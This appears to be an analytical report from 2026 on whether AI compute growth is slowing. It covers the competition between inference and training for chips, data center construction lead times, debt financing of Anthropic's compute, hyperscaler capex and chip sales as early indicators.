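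### The shortage of inference capacity in 2026

In 2026 the strongest demand for the labs' chips came from customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Most of the growth at both companies came from running models, especially for programming and for agents that do long tasks.

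No company can triple its data centers in three months. Axios reported that Anthropic's customers hit usage limits and outages, and that OpenAI offered to double its own limits when Anthropic capped use at peak hours. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent by May, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

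OpenAI was short of chips as well. Brockman told Stratechery that the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to choose its projects carefully, and gave the cancellation of its video generator, Sora, as an example. OpenAI was training Astra at about the same time. So a company short of chips may cut a product before it shrinks its largest training run.

A compute shortage makes every training run more expensive, because the developer gives up revenue or rent that the same chips could earn. It can also make runs take longer. Axios' source said Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If a run paused for six hours a day, it would take a third longer, delaying the next release even if the cluster stayed the same size.

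Better chips ease some of the competition between inference and training for compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Inference depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, and newer hardware has improved these faster than arithmetic speed. The same growth in FLOP per second therefore supports far more users than it used to, which leaves more chips for training than raw capacity alone implies. If agents keep getting more popular, customers could easily use up this extra capacity.

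A small training run is a misleading sign of weak investment. When customers want more than a company can supply, the company has reason both to give training a smaller share of its chips and to order more chips. When demand is weak, chips no longer needed to serve users become available for training, so a company might do its largest run just before it cuts its chip orders. It could also rent the spare chips to a competitor, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1.

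High demand doesn't guarantee new compute orders either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, since a company that does so could go bankrupt if customers don't appear. According to Axios, he has signaled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

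Chip rental prices can help explain a drop in training compute. If a new flagship uses less compute while rents are rising, the developer probably had a more profitable use for its chips. If rents are falling, weak demand becomes more plausible, although a large delivery of new chips would also push rents down.

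## Construction times and finance as limits on growth

GPT-5 used less compute because OpenAI had better uses for its chips, and the company's chip supply kept growing. That growth could still slow, because larger data centers take longer to build, lenders may refuse to finance them, and chip factories have limited capacity. Each limit would show up in a different place, in some cases years before it affected a training cluster or a model release.

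### Investing in stages

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a September 2025 article for Epoch AI that compute growth at AI companies would probably slow soon. They note that nobody knows what a much larger cluster would earn. The second phase of Colossus 1 needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase at a time and check what the resulting products earn before paying for more.

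These steps also get slower as they get bigger, because each new scale brings a new obstacle.

| Main obstacle | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
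| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds of chips at a few days' notice. Meta waited six months for 10,000. New machines for an existing chip factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then needs more time to reach good output. The chip maker TSMC expected to spend about three years building its Arizona factory, and permits can add several more. Taken together, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. (Edelman and Ho count lead time until the finished model is on sale, which is later than the first use of the chips.)

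One projection uses OpenAI as an example and estimates that the company had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025. It assumes 2.2-fold growth a year, because OpenAI's compute spending had risen from about $6 billion to $13 billion in a year. At that rate the stock reaches $1 trillion around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times.

A simple calculation reproduces the delay. It assumes that each stage multiplies the stock by 2.2 and that the first stage takes a year. A 2.2-fold increase is 0.34 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so if each tenfold increase adds a year, each stage lasts 0.34 years longer than the one before.

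| Stock at end of stage | Date at 2.2× a year | Length of stage | Date with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | 1.0 years | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | 1.3 years | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | 1.7 years | Mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | Mid-2029 | 2.0 years | Mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | Mid-2030 | 2.4 years | Late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | 0.9 years (partial stage) | Late 2034 |

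By the fifth stage, the stock grows only about 1.4 times a year.

Much of the delay depends on investors waiting for results. If OpenAI instead placed an order each year 2.2 times the size of the last, regardless of what the last one had earned, the sites would open 1.34 years apart. The stock would grow by a steady factor of 1.8 a year and pass $1 trillion in the second half of 2032.

Edelman and Ho described their figures as rough. They thought lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, which is already less than the year they use for the main estimate. In the calculation above, eight months gives a date of mid-2033 and four months gives early 2032. They also noted that investors might find quicker ways to judge returns than waiting for a finished product, and that companies could start on permits before they had the money.

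If they are right, the first sign of a slowdown would be longer waits between a company's large orders, and the last would be slower growth in its training runs. The argument concerns a company's total compute. They expected developers to keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that total. If OpenAI's total only doubled each year, it could still quadruple its largest run every year for about 19 months before the run's share of the total rose from 10 percent, as with GPT-6 Astra, to 30 percent, as with GPT-4.5.

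### How long large sites take

xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, which Edelman and Ho acknowledge as evidence against them. It is also an extreme case. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* reviewed 138 projects due to open in 2025, using the company's own satellite monitoring. Meta had the fastest single project, but its 11 projects took longer than the industry average.

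Epoch AI found in November 2025 that the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of total facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 data center. That site had passed 1 gigawatt by June 2026, 16 months after land clearing, which was a little slower than planned but still very fast.

Epoch AI's construction times leave out part of the lead time because they start when land clearing or construction becomes visible in satellite images or permits. Before that, the company has to find a site, secure power and raise money. Microsoft started buying land in Wisconsin in mid-2023 for a data center due in 2026. "Under two years" describes construction well, but it is too short for the whole period from decision to first use.

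OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion program, with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) gives these dates for the program's six sites of at least a gigawatt.

| Site | Planned power | Construction began | Projected completion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 | 2¼ years |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | 3¼ years |
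| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | 3¼ years |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | 3 years |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | 3 years |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | 2¾ years |

The later sites take about nine months longer than Abilene, but I think this is weak evidence that lead times are lengthening. Five sites have the same completion quarter, which suggests a program deadline more than five separate engineering estimates. The sites also open in parts, and builders expected to hand over the first buildings in Milam and Shackelford counties in late 2026, little more than a year after work began.

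The start dates are more informative, because OpenAI's partners began all five later sites before Abilene was finished, without waiting to see how a full gigawatt site performed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that by the end of April OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of US capacity, a goal it had set for 2029. It had 1.9 gigawatts running at the end of 2025.

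OpenAI does tie its spending to demand, however. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). Annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, while capacity was 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts. Revenue was therefore close to $10 billion per gigawatt each year. This steady ratio could also mean that OpenAI sold whatever its chips could supply, so that capacity drove revenue. Either way, the company could track revenue every month without waiting for the next site to open.

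### Growth since the forecast

OpenAI has grown much faster than the starting rate of 2.2 times a year that Edelman and Ho used. Chips, servers and networks cost about $20 billion per gigawatt of facility power (Epoch AI's $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, divided by the typical overhead of 1.3). The equipment in OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 was therefore worth about $38 billion, more than the table above gives for mid-2026.

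Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Vladimir Nesov, the outside analyst cited earlier for his estimate of Claude Mythos 5, thinks such figures include capacity that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's models, and puts the company's own at around 4 gigawatts. The full range of 4 to 6 gigawatts corresponds to $80 billion to $120 billion. On the path with longer lead times, OpenAI would reach that level in 2028, so these estimates put it one to two years ahead of that path. They also put it ahead of the original trend, which gives $49 billion for the end of 2026.

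The forecast was wrong about when the slowdown would start, but lead times may still lengthen with scale. Most of the sites that opened in 2026 were begun in 2024 and 2025, and the harder obstacles in the table, such as new chip factories, come later. OpenAI plans slower growth after 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year from 2025, down from 3 times a year in the two years before.

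Construction delays would appear first in satellite images and permits. In Shackelford County, workers were putting a roof on the first building in April. Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, so on that assumption a building without a roof is at least 150 days from operation. Waiting for a grid connection can also cause delays, and at least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas on site to avoid the queue. Local politics may matter more as the number of sites grows. Lordstown, Ohio, where the seventh and smallest site is located, has banned future data centers.

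Delayed or cancelled data centers don't necessarily mean less investment. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI dropped a site in Norway, paused one in Britain over energy costs and gave up an expansion in Abilene. But OpenAI had also contracted 3 gigawatts of new US capacity in the previous 90 days, and Microsoft took over a 900-megawatt site next to the one in Abilene. Forecasters can learn much more from total commitments than from individual cancellations.

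### Nesov's funding limit

Edelman and Ho expected growth to slow gradually. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov expected it to continue without slowing until funding ran out, then drop sharply. He compared the systems used to train leading models and extrapolated the trend.

| Year | Training system | FLOP per second (16-bit) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10^18 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
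| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Trend | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Trend | | $770 billion |

Each new largest system delivered 12 to 14 times as much compute as the largest one two years earlier and cost about six times as much. Nesov thought someone might barely be able to afford the 2028 system. He didn't think anyone would pay for the 2030 one unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

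If funding stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as hardware performance per dollar, about 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55. On a logarithmic scale, that is 3.7 times slower. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

The cost estimates are rough, but the date doesn't depend on them much. Nesov later added buildings and power in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, which raised the estimated cost of the Abilene system to $40–45 billion, while Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the whole site at $32 billion. Because the trend multiplies cost by 2.35 each year, a system that costs 1.7 times as much reaches any given budget only seven months sooner, and doubling the amount investors are willing to spend delays the limit by only ten months.

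Readers of the article argued that Nesov had exaggerated the slowdown. Once demand stopped growing, they said, Nvidia would probably have to accept lower profit margins, and chips would get cheaper. Nesov calculated that this could cut a system's cost by at most about 60 percent, a one-time saving equal to less than three years of progress at the slow rate. Another reader started from supply. If chip production grew 1.3-fold and chips improved 1.2-fold each year, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, which is still a large slowdown, by a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.7.

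A funding limit would appear first in chip orders. A developer with $25 billion of chips and no prospect of paying for $140 billion worth would sign smaller contracts, or none, well before its earlier orders were delivered. Another reader thought that even if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, slower AI progress wouldn't be obvious until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to make good use of a large jump in compute.

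### How Nesov revised the forecast in 2026

Nesov expected a training run at Abilene in 2026, and thought the site's 400,000 to 500,000 chips would be enough to train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That run didn't happen, and GPT-6 Astra probably used less than half that compute. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) starts instead from his 8-bit estimate for Claude Mythos 5.

| Model released in | Training compute (FLOP) | Power for training | Company's total power at end of previous year |
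|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0.3 GW | 1–2 GW |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 1 GW | 3–4 GW |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 3 GW | 10 GW |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 5 GW | 17 GW |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 7 GW | 28 GW |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 11 GW | 40 GW |

The revised forecast no longer includes a slowdown in training compute growth in 2027–2029. In it, training compute grows about fourfold a year until the models of 2029, and by a factor of about 1.7 a year after that.

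Growth in the company's total power slows earlier. The total roughly triples in 2027 but grows only by a factor of 1.7 in 2028. This slowdown isn't visible in the models of 2029, because their developers switch to Nvidia's more efficient Rubin chips and give training a similar share of the total. Growth in the largest run doesn't slow until the models of 2030. On these numbers, anyone who relied on model releases would notice the slowdown about two years after it began. The lag partly follows from Nesov's assumption that the largest run gets a quarter to a third of a company's power in most years. OpenAI's share for Astra was much lower.

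The reason for the slowdown has also changed, from limited money to limited chip production. In Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026), the current exponential growth ends after about 2028 because manufacturers run short of skilled workers and of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips. Factories then add similar amounts of compute each year. A bigger slowdown follows after about 2032, when companies retire old chips nearly as fast as they install new ones.

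One reader objected that TSMC will have learned from the shortage of factory space in 2026 and 2027 and will build more in time. Nesov answered that EUV machines matter more than buildings. Each new manufacturing process uses them for more steps per chip, so the world's yearly output of computing power may not grow much faster than the number of machines. The reader also pointed out that Google and Chinese companies are expanding. This is a fair reason to doubt any forecast based mainly on Nvidia, although other chip designers also need advanced factories.

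The labs' growing share of the world's compute points to a similar date. Median estimates from Epoch AI for the five largest labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38 to 51 percent of the running total. If the labs' compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, the labs would be using all of it between spring 2028 and spring 2029. In practice they can't reach 100 percent, because other companies need chips too. Once the labs can no longer increase their share, according to Epoch AI, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

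A chip shortage would first lengthen delivery times for new orders and raise prices. A fall in both orders and prices would instead suggest that buyers had run out of money. The difference matters for the forecast because spending can keep rising for some time in a shortage while growth in computing capacity slows.

Release intervals between model generations might lengthen too, if a new generation means ten times as many parameters. In autumn 2026, Nesov estimated that the largest practical models had grown tenfold in one year, from about 2 trillion parameters to 20 trillion. He expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that four. Developers will surely release many models between these generations.

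OpenAI's own plans allow a rough estimate of what a slowdown would do to the models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the company's spending forecasts to 2030, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI completes with a given reliability. It had doubled every seven months since 2019. Their model gives:

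future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, growth in AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, also halves. AI would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than on the old trend.

The formula assumes that new algorithms come only from more computing for experiments. It would no longer hold if AI sped up research in other ways, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. The spending forecasts also date from 2025, before the rapid growth in revenue. But if the result is roughly right, a slowdown could itself lead to models that disappoint investors.

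### Lending against future revenue

Finance has not been the limit on growth so far. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025, when it announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, much of it arranged before the company's annualized revenue rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

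A separate company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, is doing most of this borrowing instead of Anthropic. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo agreed to lend it $34.5 billion. The company buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, and the chips are collateral. The investors provide the money in about 16 installments as the equipment arrives, so the debt stays roughly in line with the hardware that secures it.

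Lenders had little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a bad year, so Broadcom, which profits when customers install more TPUs, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses. In this arrangement, called vendor-supported lending, the supplier risks its own credit to help a customer buy, without paying the purchase price up front. The debt is divided into three parts, or tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Repaid | Broadcom's support |
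|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do. On $24 billion, that saves up to $660 million in interest in the first full year. Some of the difference exists because the A2 lenders are ahead of the B lenders for repayment, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise.

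The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can take over the lease or pay to end it, and in return it received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Even with Google's support, the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent interest. Lenders also bear some risk that TeraWulf finishes late, because rent starts only when each building is ready.

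Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The case is good evidence for this because investors committed so much money before they knew how fast revenue would grow. The $4.5 billion lent without Broadcom's support is the strongest evidence, since those lenders relied on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips.

It was only 13 percent of the chip debt, though. Broadcom and the investment companies Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to about $700 billion, and Broadcom would have to support $600 billion of that if the proportions stayed the same. It's hard to imagine one supplier doing that, so unless other guarantors join, lenders will have to accept more direct risk from the labs.

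Other suppliers have become involved in similar ways. *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described a shift at OpenAI from building data centers to renting them. In August the company signed a lease for a 10-gigawatt campus with SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease covers more than five times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

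### If revenue disappoints

Leases turn an uncertain investment into fixed payments. If Anthropic's payments repay the $34.5 billion in full over five years at an average interest rate of 6 percent, they come to about $8.2 billion a year. Repaying the site debt over ten years at Lake Mariner's rate adds about $2.2 billion a year. The total is more than Anthropic's annualized revenue when it announced the plan, but less than a quarter of its annualized revenue six months later. The payments look manageable now because revenue grew fivefold. If revenue had stayed flat, Anthropic would have needed new investors to cover them.

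Suppose Anthropic defaults on the chip lease after the lenders have paid out the full amount but before it has repaid any principal. If Broadcom has the chips sold instead of taking over the lease, the loss depends on the sale price.

| Sale price of the chips | Senior lenders (A1 and A2) get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders (B) lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | $30 billion | 0 | $1.5 billion |
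| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion | $4.5 billion |

The outcome in the bottom row is more likely than it looks, because Anthropic would most likely default when demand for AI was weak, and used AI chips would then be cheap too. Broadcom and Google would face claims on their guarantees just as their own sales of AI hardware fell. The guarantees protect lenders well if Anthropic fails because a competitor overtakes it, since the competitor would want the chips, but they protect the wider industry much less if customers lose interest in AI generally. Broadcom's reported maximum of $29 billion is for this deal alone, and further deals would increase its exposure.

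Doubts about revenue should show up first in new lending. Interest on unguaranteed debt would rise, a smaller share of debt would be unguaranteed, or a deal would fail to find lenders. Orders would then fall. The change would be visible early at building sites, because the project companies borrowed before construction began, so construction would probably not start at a site without a loan.

If lending froze at the start of 2027, spending under existing deals would continue. Lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion of the chip loan by that summer, and a freeze wouldn't by itself cancel the remaining installments. Anthropic's clusters could therefore keep growing for months after investors had declined to fund the next deal, and the models trained on them would come out even later.

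Even a default might not change the size of any cluster. If Broadcom took over the lease, another developer could use the same chips in the same buildings. Satellite images would look the same, much as they did when Anthropic took over Colossus 1. But a buyer who can get a gigawatt of nearly new chips at a discount has less reason to order new ones, so chip makers would lose orders while the largest clusters were still running at full size.

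## Direct measures of spending, chips and construction

Measures taken closer to when chips are ordered can show a slowdown earlier than cluster size or release intervals can. Most of these earlier measures were still rising in late 2026, with share prices the main exception.

### Capital expenditure and guidance

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and 84 percent more than a year earlier. The table also shows how their guidance, the spending they tell investors to expect, changed over the year.

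| Company | Q3 2026 capex | Growth in a year | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | 118% | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | 114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about 30% | $140bn or more (an estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | 80% | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | 84% | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

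Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its figures cover different periods from the others. In the quarter to the end of August it spent $28.5 billion, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Holloway (2026) reported in *Oracle Q1 Results* that Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion over the whole fiscal year.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. That would be a slowdown by the definition used here if the lower growth lasted. The four spent about $250 billion in 2024 and expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, so their spending has grown by about 1.7 times a year. A trillion dollars would be growth of 37 percent, and the average quarter of 2027 would be only 19 percent larger than the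 third quarter of 2026. To keep up the old pace, they would have to spend about $1.25 trillion, and Amazon's "meaningfully more" is consistent with either total.

The first guidance for a year can also be much too low. In January the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, and by October their plans had risen by at least 12 percent. A modest first figure for 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a slowdown. Repeated cuts during the year would be better evidence if weak demand caused them. Microsoft made its October cut because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

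Subtracting spending to date from companies' annual guidance can falsely suggest a slowdown. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. To reach their guidance, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion of that and Meta $49–59 billion, while Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion. That leaves about $43 billion for Amazon, little more than half of what it spent in the third quarter. The most likely explanation is that Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

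Totals vary with the definition of spending. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026 that includes finance leases and customer prepayments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for the year by extending the past trend. A forecaster who switched sources between two readings could easily mistake the difference between them for a 5 or 10 percent change in spending.

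Some investment also moves out of the hyperscalers' capex. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Its partners therefore pay most of the construction cost. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in its latest quarter without putting up more capital, because customers prepay or bring their own hardware. If more companies do this, reported capex could level off while the industry builds as much as before.

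Capex is very regular, though, when it is defined consistently. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion. One accurate forecast is weak evidence, but if a simple trend usually predicts capex within a few percent, a 10 percent shortfall would stand out. Companies publish the figures three to four weeks after a quarter ends.

National statistics include some of the spending that moves between companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. The figure also covers smaller builders, but Epoch AI published it in June, more than two months after the quarter ended.

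### When spending passes cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined cash capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter (summarized in its *The finances of AI*). Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before it pays for investment. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex, so it is negative when capex exceeds operating cash flow.

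The forecast almost certainly came true. Without Oracle, the companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell from $150.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $62.4 billion in the third. Each new quarter in a twelve-month total replaces the same quarter of the year before, so free cash flow was about $88 billion lower in the third quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025. It had averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025. Unless the third quarter of 2025 was far above that average, the four companies had a combined negative free cash flow of roughly $36 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had a negative free cash flow of another $5.4 billion.

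Some of the shortfall had causes other than AI. Alphabet paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for its sales of AI chips, and Meta paid billions in legal settlements, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

A company can cover a shortfall by drawing on savings or borrowing, so a shortfall doesn't predict a spending cut. But it does make next year's spending depend more on lenders, at some companies more than others. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cash flow is strong while several rivals are turning to the capital markets. Oracle already has $125 billion of debt and a lower credit rating than its larger competitors. If borrowing became difficult, Oracle would probably have to cut spending long before Microsoft did.

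### Orders and commitments

Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its expected capex for the year, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. These commitments run for several years and include inventory and energy, so nobody outside the company can use them to work out how much it will spend on AI compute and when.

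The total is also slow to turn. A backlog changes by the difference between new orders and deliveries:

new orders = change in backlog + deliveries

If a company with $900 billion on order takes delivery of $50 billion a quarter and cuts its new orders by 40 percent, from $100 billion a quarter to $60 billion, its backlog still grows by $10 billion a quarter. New orders are therefore a better measure for forecasters to follow than the backlog, although companies disclose them less often.

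Oracle sells cloud computing capacity, and its contracted future revenue rose by $26 billion in the quarter, to $664 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), a report on the company's September earnings call. The new AI contracts were worth about four times the $7.4 billion its cloud infrastructure business earned that quarter, so customers were ordering capacity much faster than Oracle supplied it. Oracle doesn't expect revenue from these contracts until June 2027 at the earliest, when its fiscal 2028 starts, so a drop in signings would appear at least nine months before a drop in the capacity customers use. Contracts are imperfect evidence, though, because customers who run out of money can't honor them.

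Rental prices show whether customers want capacity now, and Oracle's are hard to reconcile with weak demand. The company said it had renewed or resold every chip contract that expired in the quarter at 20 percent above the old price, although most of the chips were at least four years old.

### Chip sales

Suppliers' sales include chips bought by companies that publish no accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, even if they are not yet running.

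The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, but the faster growth started from a very low base. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth. Nvidia's revenue from computing products grew 3.4-fold in the fiscal year to January 2024 and 2.6-fold in the next. The 2023 growth rate couldn't have lasted long, so the slowdown doesn't show that buyers were losing interest.

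The hint of a further slowdown isn't statistically significant, and it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. Nvidia hadn't recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, and some buyers may have preferred to wait. Sales of a single chip can be misleading when a new generation arrives. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 to 681,000, but Nvidia also sold 201,000 of the much faster B200s, so the total computing power sold rose. If the B200 had come a quarter later, that total might have dipped even if buyers hadn't changed their plans.

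If the lull occurred because buyers were waiting for Rubin, sales should jump once Nvidia delivers it in volume. If sales keep growing slowly for several quarters after that, weaker investment becomes a better explanation, although a chip shortage could have the same effect.

The estimates are too rough to show a slowdown quickly. Most have a 90 percent range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If growth fell from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year, sales would take more than nine months to fall below the old trend by that factor. A forecaster could detect the slowdown somewhat sooner, because an error that affects every quarter equally doesn't change the growth rate. But Epoch AI also converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming constant sales within each period, which blurs any turning point.

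Revisions can also be large. In March 2026, Epoch AI reduced its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of Amazon's disclosures, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36 percent after changing its assumptions about the mix of models.

It also matters whether a growth rate refers to new sales or to all the chips in existence, because a slowdown shows up later in total capacity than in sales. Epoch AI once reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that figure was for total capacity and included the surge of 2023. If quarterly sales have been growing 2.5 times a year for a long time, the latest quarter makes up about a fifth of all capacity ever sold. If sales then stayed flat for a year, total capacity would still grow by 80 percent.

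Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, during Nvidia's possible lull. That was about 65 percent more than in the second quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their total computing power grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. "Third quarter" probably means Broadcom's fiscal quarter, which ended on July 31, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom’s Q3 Earnings Through 2028*.

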